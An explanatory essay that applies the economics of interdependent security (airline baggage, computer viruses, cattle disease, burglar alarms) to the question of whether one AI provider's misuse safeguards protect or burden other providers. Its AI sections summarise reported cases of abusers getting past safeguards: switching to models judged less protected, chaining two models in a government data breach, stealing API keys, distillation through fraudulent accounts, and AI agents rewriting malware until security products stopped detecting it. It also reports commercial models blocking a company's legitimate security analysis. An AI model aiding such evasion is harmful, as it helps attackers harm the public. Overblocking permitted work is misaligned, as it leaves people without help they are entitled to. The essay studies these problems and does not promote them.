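# Does One AI Provider's Blocking of Misuse Protect Other Providers or Send the Misuse to Them?

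## The interdependent-security game and how AI providers fit it

In economics, interdependent security concerns parties who each decide whether to pay for protection when the risk to each depends partly on what the others decide. Economists first worked out the theory for airline baggage and computer networks, and related work covers vaccination, livestock disease and power grids. The companies that run AI models are in a similar position. Each decides how much to spend on stopping people from using its model for hacking, fraud or weapons work, and each decision may change how much of that activity the other companies see. It is disputed whether blocking at one company makes the others safer or sends them the same people.

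Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from mid-2026 in which blocked misuse moved to other models. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract the hacking skills of Fable, the most capable model that Anthropic, a US company, then offered to the general public. Fable's protections spoiled the results until Zhipu gave up. The staff then switched to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and to the leading model of another US company, expressly because they judged the protections there to be weaker. This is not a typical case of AI-assisted crime, since Zhipu wanted training material for its own models, and the account comes from the company that Zhipu was copying.

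A *provider* is a company or group that runs an AI model for others to use. *Misuse* is using a model to harm others, and an *abuser* is a person or group that does this. A *safeguard* is anything a provider does to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring use, checking identities or banning accounts. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to stop, and a *universal jailbreak* works for most requests in a field of misuse, such as biological weapons. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, so users can run it without a provider and remove its safeguards.

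### Two airlines and one bomb

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, built their model around a bomb in an airline's baggage. The real case behind it is Pan Am flight 103. According to Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, terrorists checked in a bag at Malta, on an airline with minimal security. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it, and exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. Pan Am was exposed to the risk from bags checked in with other airlines, however carefully it screened bags at its own desks.

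In the model, each of two identical airlines decides whether to pay c per trip to screen the bags its own passengers check in. If an airline does not screen, there is a probability p that a bomb comes in through its check-in and explodes on its own plane, and a probability q that a bomb comes in the same way, is transferred to the other airline and explodes there. Screening reduces both probabilities to zero. Neither airline has time to inspect transferred bags. An airline loses L if a bomb explodes on its plane, and a second explosion would add nothing to that loss. *Contagion* is the passing of a loss from an unprotected party to others, and q measures it.

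Kunreuther and Heal work through an example with p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1000 and c = 185. The probabilities are unrealistically high for air travel, but they keep the arithmetic easy. With these values, each airline's expected cost per trip is as follows.

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | A: c = 185<br>B: c = 185 | A: c + qL = 285<br>B: pL = 200 |
| **A does not screen** | A: pL = 200<br>B: c + qL = 285 | A: pL + (1 − p)qL = 280<br>B: pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

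The last cell includes the factor (1 − p) because a bomb from the other airline does extra damage only if the airline's own bomb has not already destroyed the plane.

If B screens, A pays 185 with screening and 200 without, so it screens. If B does not screen, A pays 285 with screening and 280 without, so it does not screen. B faces the same choice. The game therefore has two *Nash equilibria*, or sets of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. In one, both airlines screen and each pays 185, and in the other, neither screens and each pays 280. Both would prefer the first, but an airline that expects the other not to screen has no reason to screen.

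The range of costs that produces this double outcome follows from the same two comparisons. If the other airline screens, screening pays when c < pL. If the other does not, screening pays when c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L. Both equilibria exist when c lies between the two limits:

p(1 − q)L < c < pL

In the example, that range is 180 to 200. (The 2002 manuscript reverses these bounds in one place but gives them correctly a few pages later.) Below 180 an airline screens whatever the other does, and above 200 it never screens. Between 200 and 280 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither airline screens even though both would be better off if they both did.

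The gap between the limits is pqL, here 20, because an unprotected airline would face both its own bomb and an imported one with probability pq. Screening its own bags would not prevent the loss in that case, since the imported bomb would destroy the plane anyway. Contagion therefore makes protecting oneself less valuable, and protection by the other airline restores that value. Economists call such choices *strategic complements*, meaning that more protection by one party makes the others want to protect themselves more. With *strategic substitutes*, more protection by one party makes the others want to protect themselves less.

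All of this depends on the assumption that a plane can only blow up once. In their 2004 general model, Heal and Kunreuther multiply p by a number α in the cost of going unprotected, which becomes pL + (1 − αp)qL in the two-airline case. With α = 1, the damage happens at most once. With α = 0, the damages add up, and an airline screens whenever c < pL, no matter what the other does. The other airline's negligence still costs it qL, but that cost no longer affects its decision. One party's protection can therefore make another safer without making it more willing to protect itself.

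### More parties, and a virus in place of a bomb

With n airlines, a dangerous bag from any unprotected one is equally likely to reach each of the others, so it reaches a given airline with probability q/(n − 1). Kunreuther and Heal write X(n,0) for the expected loss that contagion inflicts on an airline when none of the other n − 1 is protected. The chance that it escapes all of their bombs is [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n − 1), which gives

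X(n,0) = {1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n − 1)} L, with the limit (1 − e^(−q)) L as n grows.

A computer virus behaves differently. An infected machine can pass the virus to every other machine on the network and still have it, so each unprotected machine threatens a given one with the full probability q. The chance of escaping them all is now (1 − q)^(n − 1), and

X(n,0) = [1 − (1 − q)^(n − 1)] L, with the limit L.

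In both cases, a party will protect itself when nobody else does only if c < p[L − X(n,0)]. When c lies between that threshold and pL, identical parties have two equilibria, one in which all of them protect themselves and one in which none do. There is no equilibrium in which only some do, because protection is worth more to a party with fewer unprotected neighbours. If it were worth the cost to every party but one, it would also be worth the cost to the last, which has no unprotected neighbours. Parties with different costs can reach a mixed outcome. With two airlines, the first will screen and the second will not if the first's cost is below p(1 − q)L and the second's is above pL.

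The numbers of the earlier example, carried through both formulas, show how far the two cases drift apart.

| Parties | X, bomb | Threshold for protecting alone, bomb | X, virus | Threshold for protecting alone, virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 180.0 | 100.0 | 180.0 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 180.9 | 612.6 | 77.5 |
| 50 | 95.3 | 180.9 | 994.3 | 1.1 |
| limit | 95.2 | 181.0 | 1000.0 | 0.0 |

(For ten airlines the 2002 manuscript gives X as 19.1. That figure is pX, the amount by which contagion lowers the threshold; X itself is 95.7, and the threshold of 180.9 is right.)

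For airlines, the size of the group hardly matters. More airlines mean more possible sources of a bomb, but each bomb can reach only one of them. Even if every unprotected airline were certain to pass on a bomb (q = 1), the contagion loss in a very large group would be 63% of L, and protection would keep 37% of the value it has for an airline on its own. In a computer network exposed to a virus, that value shrinks to nothing as the group grows. With fifty unprotected machines, an owner who would pay up to 200 to protect an isolated machine will pay about 1. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) explain that a bomb, unlike a virus, loses its capacity to do damage after one incident.

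### What passes between AI providers

In the AI version of the game, providers take the place of airlines. Then p is the chance, over some period, that an abuser gets serious misuse out of a provider's model by working on that model directly, and q is the chance that something from another provider causes that misuse. L is the provider's loss from the misuse. The cost c covers engineers, computing power for filters, staff who investigate accounts, and the loss of honest customers whom safeguards turn away. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, relays an account from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, of being turned away like this. Its staff wanted help analysing an attack on their own systems, but the commercial models blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it themselves.

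These quantities are hard to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the airline externality to financial firms whose AI agents run on a shared model. They prove that such firms underinvest in prevention, and that the shortfall grows in proportion to how much each firm endangers the others. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call calibration the central open problem. AI providers also differ from one another, whereas the airlines in the base game are identical. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model it covers, and reports that safeguards vary greatly by company and by field of misuse.

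The harder part of the mapping is the bag, since more than one kind of thing can travel from provider to provider.

A jailbreak technique, like a virus, can spread without being used up. It is usually a piece of text or a way of framing a request, so an abuser still has it after using it a thousand times or posting it on a forum. If the same technique works on many models, its discovery at the weakest provider exposes the others too, and a provider whose model yields few jailbreaks helps protect the rest. This protection is a positive *externality*, a benefit that one party's choice brings to others. If techniques mostly fail on models other than the one they were made for, q is small and so is the externality.

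An abuser's effort, by contrast, goes into one place at a time, like a burglar's, so time spent on one company's model is not available for another's. That alone doesn't determine whether one provider's safeguards protect the others, because a bomb also does its damage only once. The outcome depends on what the protection does to the threat. In Kunreuther and Heal's cases, one airline's screening protects other airlines because it removes the bombs it finds, while a visible burglar alarm makes neighbouring houses likelier targets because the burglar is free to try them instead. Most AI safeguards work like the alarm, since a person who meets a refusal or loses an account is still free to act on the same intentions. Anthropic says that it shares intelligence on abusers with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, which is the part of its work most like removing a bomb.

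*Displacement* is the movement of attacks from a protected target to a less protected one. It requires a *strategic attacker*, who looks at the protection before picking a target. In the base game, p and q stay fixed whatever the airlines do, which amounts to a *random attack* that ignores protection. Heal and Kunreuther considered strategic attackers in 2003, noting that terrorists will try the airlines with the weakest security, so better security at one airline raises the danger to others.

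The burglar comparison is weak because an abuser can use two models in a single job. In December 2025 a hacker began a month-long series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), citing research by the security company Gambit, reports that the hacker relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude and turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or the hacker needed more information. OpenAI said that its tools had refused. That is hard to accept for the whole operation, because a later account, Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*, reports that the attackers built a program that ran stolen data through ChatGPT, produced 2,597 reports on material from 305 servers, and fed those back to Claude. Each model made the other more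 useful to the attackers, so a firm block at either might have reduced the misuse at both.

Attackers can also take access and outputs from one company to another. Access usually comes through an API key, a string of characters that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into handing over the vendor's keys for several providers at once. The group then used similar techniques to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. A stolen key stops working once the owner cancels it or the credit runs out, so in that respect it resembles the bomb. But this leak was at a customer of the providers, and screening by one provider would not have closed it for the others.

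Other companies can, however, train their own models on a provider's outputs, a practice called *distillation*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies ran through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In a later report on misuse, Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help an abuser reach dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because these companies are its competitors. If Anthropic is right, one provider's failure to stop copying can put a capable but poorly guarded model on the market, where any abuser turned away by careful providers can use it.

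Two features of the airline game fit AI less well than the list of parts suggests. One is the rule that nobody inspects transferred bags. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) notes that in several models of this kind, a party can reduce only the risk that starts with itself. The exception among airlines was El Al, which inspected bags from other carriers. For an airline like that, the incentives reverse. With the earlier numbers, full protection saves it 280 when the other airline is careless and only 200 when the other is careful. Protection is then a strategic substitute, and at any cost between 200 and 280, exactly one of two such airlines will pay for it. AI filters resemble El Al's inspections because they read every request, wherever the abuser picked up the wording. But they also miss some misuse, and a jailbreak that arrives from elsewhere has already beaten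 somebody's safeguards. Providers probably fall between the two cases, so it is unclear whether one provider's spending encourages the others to spend or lets them spend less.

The other feature is the rule that damage happens only once. This may suit a catastrophe after which a second would hardly change the provider's position, but it does not suit fraud, where a thousand scams do roughly a thousand times the harm of one. For harms that add up, α is close to 0, and a provider's incentive to match its neighbours' choice mostly disappears.

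### Losses that fall on outsiders

An airline that loses a plane bears much of the loss itself, and in the game it bears all of L. Misuse of an AI model mostly hurts people who have no part in the game. Gambit reported that the hacker in the Mexican case took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, though two of the victims it listed, the national electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, denied a breach. The two AI companies banned accounts and answered questions from reporters. Any harm to their reputations was a different kind of loss from the one suffered by the agencies and the people in their files.

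A provider has less incentive to protect itself when it bears only part of the harm from an incident. Let H be the whole harm and suppose, purely for illustration, that the provider bears a tenth of it. Take H = 1000 and keep p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and c = 185. The provider's L is now 100, so protection is worth at most pL = 20 to it, and it will not pay 185 whatever the other provider does. Yet if neither protects itself, the expected harm connected with each is still 280, well above the cost of preventing it. The range of costs in which two equilibria exist has moved down to between 18 and 20. A promise from the other party was enough to make screening worthwhile in the airline example, but it would not change the provider's decision here, because the provider bears only a small fraction of the harm that its safeguards prevent.

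Kunreuther and Heal discuss such outside losses only briefly. They give the economic disruption that a building's collapse causes, and that its owner does not pay for, as a reason for building codes. They also examine liability. If an airline had to pay for the damage its bags did to the other airline, it would screen whenever c < (p + q)L. In the example, that limit is 300, whereas the airline would pay at most 200 to protect itself. For AI, making providers liable to outsiders would be the larger step, because it would raise L towards H. Kunreuther and Heal's doubt about liability also applies to AI. Investigators needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag had destroyed flight 103, and a court would face a similar task if a hacker used Claude for one part of a break-in and ChatGPT for another.

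Outside losses distort the incentive in a second way. A provider benefits equally whether an abuser gives up or moves to a competitor, since either way the misuse no longer happens on its model and its own L is zero. The victim is spared only if the abuser gives up. So a provider may spend too little on safeguards overall and still favour those that mainly turn abusers away over those that stop them for good.

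### Two things to measure

*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) includes both externalities in one model. More security at one party reduces contagion to the others, but it also pushes the attacker towards other parties' assets. The balance of these two effects determines whether misuse at other providers rises or falls. Total harm across all victims can move in a different direction from misuse at other providers.

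Suppose a provider blocks 100 abusers. Sixty give up, and the other 40 move to a second provider and do what they would have done at the first. Misuse at the second provider rises by 40 cases, and total harm falls by 60 cases' worth. If the second provider's model let each of the 40 do three times the damage, total harm would rise by 20 cases' worth. If the 40 instead ran an open-weight model on their own machines, misuse at other providers would not change, but the victims of those 40 would be no better off than before the block.

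## The view that one provider's blocking protects the others

Livestock farming gives this view its best support. A farmer who keeps disease out of a herd also protects the herds nearby, because animals that never catch an infection cannot pass it on. If AI misuse works the same way, every attempt that one company blocks reduces the misuse other companies face, and total harm falls. A more ambitious version adds that a company with strong safeguards gives the others a reason to strengthen theirs. Research on farms strongly supports the idea that one farm's precautions protect its neighbours, but whether they also make the neighbours more careful depends on the kind of risk.

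### How a healthy herd protects its neighbours

Bovine viral diarrhoea, a cattle disease common in the UK and much of Europe, shows how the protection works. Most infected cattle recover within about three weeks and are then immune for life. But when a cow catches the virus early in pregnancy, her calf may be born with a permanent infection and shed large amounts of virus until it dies. No reliable test exists for an unborn calf, so a farmer can sell a healthy-looking pregnant cow whose calf is born infected on the buyer's farm. The calf then infects other pregnant cows, some of which produce permanently infected calves. About 65% of UK beef herds buy breeding cattle in a given year, so the disease can spread easily between herds.

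A farmer who vaccinates the breeding cows, or who tests the herd and culls permanently infected animals, can break this chain before the sale. *Livestock Disease Management for Trading Across Different Regulatory Regimes* (Bate, Jones and colleagues, 2018) simulated pairs of farms over five years, in which one farm sold cattle to the other and the seller started with one infected calf. Vaccination and culling by the seller each spared the buyer substantial losses, and doing both spared it the most. The buyer could also cut its risk by acting alone. These results come from a model with assumed values, such as an 85% drop in infected calves after vaccination, and not from a trial on working farms. But the mechanism is simple, because culling an infected animal removes a source of virus without sending that virus to another farm.

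### Spread within a region and entry into it

The neighbours may respond to this protection by taking more or less care. The agricultural economist David Hennessy separates two kinds of risk in *Biosecurity and Infectious Animal Disease* (2005). When a disease is already in a region, farmers try to stop it from spreading to their own herds. Their efforts are substitutes, so each farmer does less when the neighbours do more. When the disease has not yet arrived, farmers try to keep it out of the region, and their efforts are complements, so each does more when the neighbours do more.

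An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten farms each stand to lose 1000. In the spread case, each unprotected neighbour has a 10% chance of infecting a given farm, and protection blocks infection completely. In the entry case, each unprotected farm has a 10% chance of letting the disease into the region, and if it gets in, each of the ten farms loses 1000. The table shows the most a farmer would pay for protection.

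| Unprotected neighbours | Against spread | Against entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 612.6 | 38.7 |
| 5 | 409.5 | 59.0 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

When the neighbours are careful, a farmer has little left to fear from a disease's spread but more to gain from preventing its entry, because keeping it off one farm helps only if nobody else lets it in. Hennessy (2007) explains in *Economic Aspects of Agricultural and Food Biosecurity in the United States* that farmers who expect others to be careless may conclude that they have little control over the outcome. Those who expect others to do their part may see themselves as the weak link, which gives them a strong incentive to act. He therefore puts much weight on communication between farms.

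If losses add up, a neighbour's protection has no effect on a farmer's choice, as in the airline game with α = 0. Hennessy (2015), in *Animal Health Economics*, describes a two-farm game of this kind. Each farm introduces a disease with probability p and then passes it to the other with probability q. A farm can pay c to remove its own risk of introducing the disease. If neither farm pays, each expects to lose pL + pqL, where L is the loss from one infection. If c is between pL and pL + pqL, both farms would gain if both paid, but neither does. With p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and L = 1000, that range is 200 to 300.

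### Voluntary schemes on farms

Farmers have tried to organise mutual protection, with mixed success. *Modelling the effectiveness of collaborative schemes for disease and pest outbreak prevention* (Bate, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that voluntary schemes against Johne's disease, a cattle infection that lowers productivity, failed to attract wide membership in Australia, the US and the UK. Registration with a US national system for tracing animals was also voluntary. By March 2007 about 26% of livestock farms had registered, according to Hennessy, with rates of 63% in Pennsylvania and 8% in neighbouring Ohio. This gap is consistent with farmers copying those around them, though the two states may simply have promoted the system differently.

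Bate and colleagues modelled such a scheme as a coalition that each farm can choose to join. Members then choose the level of protection that is best for the group, while outsiders choose what is best for themselves. A farm loses money if it becomes infected, and also if a neighbour does, because of trade bans and limits on moving stock. A coalition is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

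Without government support, the stable coalitions in the model were either small or did little to improve protection. Farms outside a coalition benefited from its members' efforts without contributing. Support reserved for members, such as agreed compensation after an outbreak or looser rules on moving livestock, could get every farm to join. The model leaves out infection spreading from farm to farm, so it probably understates how much members protect their neighbours. Even so, its results are a reason not to assume that a few careful parties will get the rest to join them.

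Help for farms after an outbreak can make them less careful. *Economic Perspectives on Farm Biosecurity* (2025), a review of the obstacles to disease prevention on farms, reports that several governments pay market value for culled animals however careless the farm was, which weakens the incentive to prevent disease. Hennessy (2005), in *Behavioral Incentives, Equilibrium Endemic Disease, and Health Management Policy for Farmed Animals*, finds a similar problem with better methods of clearing disease from a herd, which can leave a region worse off because farmers who have less to fear from infection take fewer precautions.

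### Tipping

In some games, a few parties can change what everyone else does. Kunreuther and Heal's general model of 2004 starts from an equilibrium in which nobody pays for protection. A *critical coalition* is a group that makes protection worthwhile for everybody outside it if all its members protect themselves. The resulting move from no protection to full protection is called *tipping*. A *minimum critical coalition* has the fewest members of any critical coalition, so it would stop working if any member left.

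Their example has three airlines, each of which loses 1000 if a bomb explodes on its plane. Screening costs airlines 1 and 2 85 each, and it costs airline 3 200. If airline 1 or 2 does not screen, it has a 10% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to any given other airline. If airline 3 does not screen, these chances are 20% and 30%.

When nobody else screens, screening is worth this much to airline 1:

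0.1 × 1000 × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.3) = 63

That is less than 85, so airline 1 does not screen. If airline 3 starts to screen, the last factor disappears and the value rises to 90, so airline 1 now pays the 85. The same holds for airline 2. Airline 3 is therefore a minimum critical coalition by itself. Airline 1 could not play this part, since its screening would raise the value to airline 2 only to 70. (The paper's diagrams print 75, which does not fit its own formula.)

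All three airlines benefit. Expected costs fall from 433 to 85 for airlines 1 and 2, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3. But airline 3 will not screen first, because screening is worth only 162 to it while the others do nothing. A payment of slightly more than 38 would persuade it to screen. Airlines 1 and 2 would each gain 348 from the change, so they could easily afford to pay this. Persuading all three separately, with each expecting the others not to screen, would cost 82.

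Sometimes the change comes in steps. If screening cost airline 2 95 instead of 85, airline 3's decision would persuade only airline 1. With both of them screening, the value to airline 2 would rise to 100, and it would follow. (The paper has airlines 1 and 2 in the opposite order, which does not fit these costs.)

In *Supermodularity and Tipping*, Heal and Kunreuther (2006) show that a few parties adopting protection can lead all the rest to adopt it whenever each party's protection raises the return on everyone else's and there are two equilibria, one with no protection and one with full protection. Under the model's assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the rest, called the minimum critical coalition, is also the cheapest to persuade, and it consists of the parties that endanger others most. The best party to start with is therefore the one whose carelessness most discourages the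 others from adopting protection, which need not be the largest or the most respected.

The size of the coalition depends heavily on the kind of threat that passes between the parties. With ten identical parties and the numbers used earlier for bombs and viruses (p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1000 and c = 185), three airlines that screen for bombs are enough to persuade the other seven. With a computer virus, nine of the ten owners must protect their machines before the last one will, because a single unprotected machine cuts the value of protection to 180, which is less than c.

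No critical coalition exists if losses simply add up, as in Hennessy's two-farm game, or if protection stops threats from every source, as El Al's inspections did.

In this model, tipping is easier when attackers choose their targets, because airlines that do not yet screen face more danger and so have a stronger reason to start.

### Fines, liability and industry rules

Where no coalition forms, a government can change the costs. In their 2002 paper, Kunreuther and Heal calculate the smallest fine that makes protection worthwhile even for a party that expects nobody else to protect itself. With X(n,0) again standing for the expected loss from contagion when none of the others is protected, the fine F must satisfy

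F > c − p[L − X(n,0)]

For ten airlines, p[L − X(n,0)] is 180.9 (the manuscript prints 80.9 here). Screening costs 185, so a fine of just over 4 is enough to make an airline screen. For ten machines exposed to a virus, the value is 77.5, so the fine has to exceed 107. A subsidy of the same size changes the decision in the same way but costs the government money, whereas nobody has to pay a fine that works.

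Liability would also change the decision. An airline that had to pay for the damage it did to the other would screen whenever c < (p + q)L, or at any cost below 300 in the two-airline example. Insurance could have a similar effect if one insurer covered both airlines, since it would bear both losses and could insist on screening. Separate insurers don't have this reason to care about the damage their customers do to others.

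An industry association might get the same result without government action. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could have required screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that did not comply. AI providers would find this harder to copy, because abusers do not usually move between them through a transfer that the receiving provider could refuse. The AI industry already has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, through which companies can share information.

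### The case for AI

For AI, the argument is that abusers can use what they gain from one success in later attacks. In its 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They stole keys to AI models during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. They would not have had that key if the earlier break-in had failed. On this view, blocking an abuser early at one company leaves them with less stolen access, fewer working tools and less money to use at the next, which reduces both misuse at other providers and total harm.

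Blocked abusers may also gain less experience. The comparison with cattle is weaker here because an abuser can learn from failure. A refusal may reveal which wording triggers a filter, and the abuser can use that knowledge on another model.

A provider that detects a new method of misuse can also warn the others. Anthropic hopes that its findings will "help other developers recognize similar patterns on their own platforms", and says it uses what it learns from each case to strengthen its own safeguards. In principle, such sharing can help a great deal, because companies can reuse a description of an attack as widely as abusers can reuse the attack.

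The same report gives reasons to doubt that such warnings keep up with attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-backed group used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. That campaign was stopped, but by September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. In another case, AI agents working for a Russian espionage group checked whether security products detected the group's malicious software and rewrote it until they no longer did. This case involved security software, but abusers could try the same approach on an AI provider's filters.

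Safeguards at a leading company might also set a standard for the rest. Hennessy's 2015 presentation describes such a mechanism in voluntary testing for Johne's disease. As farmers with healthy herds test and declare their results, the average health of the undeclared herds falls. Buyers then pay less for cattle from those herds, which gives more farmers a reason to test. Similarly, if a few AI companies published convincing tests of their safeguards, companies that published none could look suspicious.

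But a cattle buyer pays for a healthy cow because a sick one would infect the buyer's own herd. A business that buys access to an AI model gains much less when the provider refuses to help a stranger commit fraud, and it loses something when the provider's filters block its own legitimate work. So customers alone are unlikely to make strong safeguards the norm. Pressure from governments or insurers would be more promising.

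The case is stronger for catastrophes that would affect the whole industry. Bate and colleagues' 2021 paper puts the cost of the UK's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak at an estimated $9 billion, most of it from culling, movement restrictions and other efforts to contain the disease and reopen trade. Farms with healthy animals suffered too. Similarly, if criminals used one company's model in a biological attack, governments might restrict every company's models, however careful the others had been. Each provider would then have a stake in the weakest one's safeguards, as farmers do when they try to keep a disease out of their region. A second attack might also add little to the restrictions already in place, so the losses from separate attacks would not simply add up. Under those conditions, safeguards would be complements and tipping would be possible.

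Even then, a strict leader might not be the company that prompts the others to adopt safeguards. In the three-airline example, the others start to protect themselves once the most dangerous airline does. If the leading AI company already has strong safeguards, the others have already taken that into account, and persuading the company with the weakest safeguards to strengthen them could achieve more.

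### Which of the assumptions AI providers meet

The farm argument assumes that those who pay for protection also bear the losses. Farmers bear a large part of them, but AI providers bear only a small part of the harm from misuse. In the earlier illustration, where a provider bore a tenth of the harm, protection was worth at most 20 to it, so no coalition could persuade it to spend 185. With two providers, a fine would have to exceed 167 to make either one buy protection, compared with 5 for the airlines. Each provider would pay at most 30 for protection if it were liable for the other's losses as well as its own, and at most 300 if it were liable for the whole harm, including harm to the public.

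Tipping also requires that enough parties can protect themselves. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse, but cannot restore that training once users have removed it from their own copies. This matters most for jailbreaks, which can spread from one model to another. If abusers can develop them on an unprotected model and use them on others, that model is like a machine whose owner will never protect it. In the ten-machine example, one such machine keeps the value of protection at 180 for every other owner, below the cost of 185.

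Protection on a farm stops an infection from spreading further. Blocking by an AI provider does the same for the products of misuse, because a phishing program that a model never writes cannot help anyone attack a second company. But a banned abuser can still go to another provider.

Finally, AI abusers can often choose their target, unlike an infection. Hennessy's 2007 paper treats deliberate attacks separately because suitable incentives can lead farmers to take account of one another but are unlikely to win over a terrorist. Some AI abusers are closer to a random threat, such as a criminal with a stolen key who may use whichever model the key gives access to, regardless of its safeguards. But most people who want help with a fraud can compare several models in an afternoon and keep using the one that refuses least.

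## The view that blocking sends misuse to less protected providers

On this view, safeguards at one provider mostly change where misuse happens and do little to reduce it. A blocked abuser moves to a model with weaker safeguards, the victims are no better off, and the careful provider has spent money only to move the misuse elsewhere. Economists first made this argument about burglars, and later about computer networks whose attacker can see how well each machine is defended. In both settings, people can spend too much on protection, whereas the usual worry about airlines and farms is that they spend too little.

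### One alarm in a street of ten houses

Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar who will rob one of n identical houses, chosen at random, so each house has a 1/n chance of being robbed. One owner then installs an alarm that always detects intruders and puts up a sign advertising it. The burglar avoids that house and still robs one of the others, so the risk to each of them rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1).

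The owner's expected loss falls by L/n. Each neighbour's expected loss rises by

L/(n − 1) − L/n = L/[n(n − 1)]

The n − 1 neighbours together lose L/n, the same amount the owner gained, so the street as a whole is poorer by the price of the alarm. With ten houses and L = 1000, the owner saves 100 and each of the nine neighbours loses about 11.

Every alarm also makes the next one more valuable. If k houses already have alarms, an alarm is worth L/(n − k) to an owner without one.

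| Alarms already in the street | Value of one more to its owner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 125 |
| 5 | 200 |
| 8 | 500 |
| 9 | 1000 |

Kunreuther and Heal conclude that every owner buys an alarm if it costs less than L/n and none does if it costs more. They add that if some owners install alarms for another reason, such as an insurer's demand, the rest have more reason to follow. Suppose ten owners face a loss of 1000 and alarms cost 120, so that no owner would buy the first. If an insurer makes two owners install them anyway, an alarm is worth 125 to each of the other eight, and they buy too. The street then spends 1200 to avoid a loss of 1000. If the burglar just goes to the next street, the alarms have only moved the burglary there.

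Protection choices are strategic complements here, as they are for airlines, meaning that each party has more reason to protect itself when others do. An airline screens bags because other airlines' screening makes its own more effective, while a householder buys an alarm because the neighbours' alarms make burglars more likely to choose that house.

### Visible and hidden precautions

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, trace the idea to de Meza and Gould (1992), who showed in *The Social Efficiency of Private Decisions to Enforce Property Rights* that owners in a competitive economy may spend more or less than is efficient on guarding their property. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, cites two earlier sources, a 1986 draft by de Meza and Gould and a 1978 article in which Charles Clotfelter pointed out that one victim's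 incentives can differ from those of victims as a group.

Shavell separates three effects of a precaution against theft. It may reduce what a thief takes once inside (theft reduction), and it may send the thief to another house (diversion). If everybody takes more care, stealing pays less wherever the thief goes, so thieves steal less (deterrence). A single household ignores deterrence because its own precautions hardly change what theft pays across a town.

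When thieves can see a precaution, such as iron bars on a window, a household buys it for theft reduction and diversion. If all households decided together, they would buy it for theft reduction and deterrence, because there would be no unbarred houses to divert thieves to. Households deciding separately therefore buy too much if diversion is stronger than deterrence, and too little if deterrence is stronger. In Shavell's example of stronger diversion, one household's bars may be almost certain to send a thief elsewhere, while bars on every house might cut thefts by only half.

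A safe that a thief cannot see from outside does not send the thief to another house, so households acting alone always buy fewer safes than they would if they decided together. Ayres and Levitt's *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* is about hidden car trackers, which work in a similar way.

Shavell also compares private choices with what is best for society. In that comparison he leaves out the value of the stolen goods, because theft only transfers them to someone else. That would be an odd way to count the harm from AI misuse, so for AI it is better to compare private choices with what potential victims would choose together.

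### A computer network under random attack

Acemoglu and colleagues' model combines contagion with protection that each party can buy in any amount. Each computer's owner chooses q, the probability that it is immune to a virus, and pays a cost that rises with q. An attacker then sends a virus to one computer, and it spreads along the network's links through every computer that is not immune. The owner of each infected computer loses 1.

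In the first version of the model, the attack is equally likely to hit any computer. Each owner buys protection until a little more would cost as much as the risk it removes. Neighbours' protection lowers that risk by making the virus less likely to arrive, so an owner buys less when the neighbours buy more. Protection choices are therefore strategic substitutes, as they are for farmers once a disease is in their region.

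Their main example is a star network, in which one hub links to four outer computers that have no links to each other. In the equilibrium they describe, the hub's owner chooses an immunity level of 0.2 and the outer owners choose 1, or full immunity. The virus reaches an outer computer directly with probability 0.2 and through the poorly protected hub with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The total of 0.36 is enough to justify full protection. The hub's four neighbours are immune, so its owner faces only the risk of a direct hit and chooses little protection.

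Only the hub can catch the virus in this equilibrium, and the expected number of infections is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the arrangement that is best for everyone together, the hub has full protection and the four outer computers have 0.2 each. The virus cannot pass through the hub, but a direct hit can still infect any outer computer, so the expected number of infections is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64. The owners are better off in this arrangement even though it has four times as many expected infections as the equilibrium.

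| | Equilibrium | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the hub | 0.2 | 1 |
| Protection of each outer computer | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected infections | 0.16 | 0.64 |
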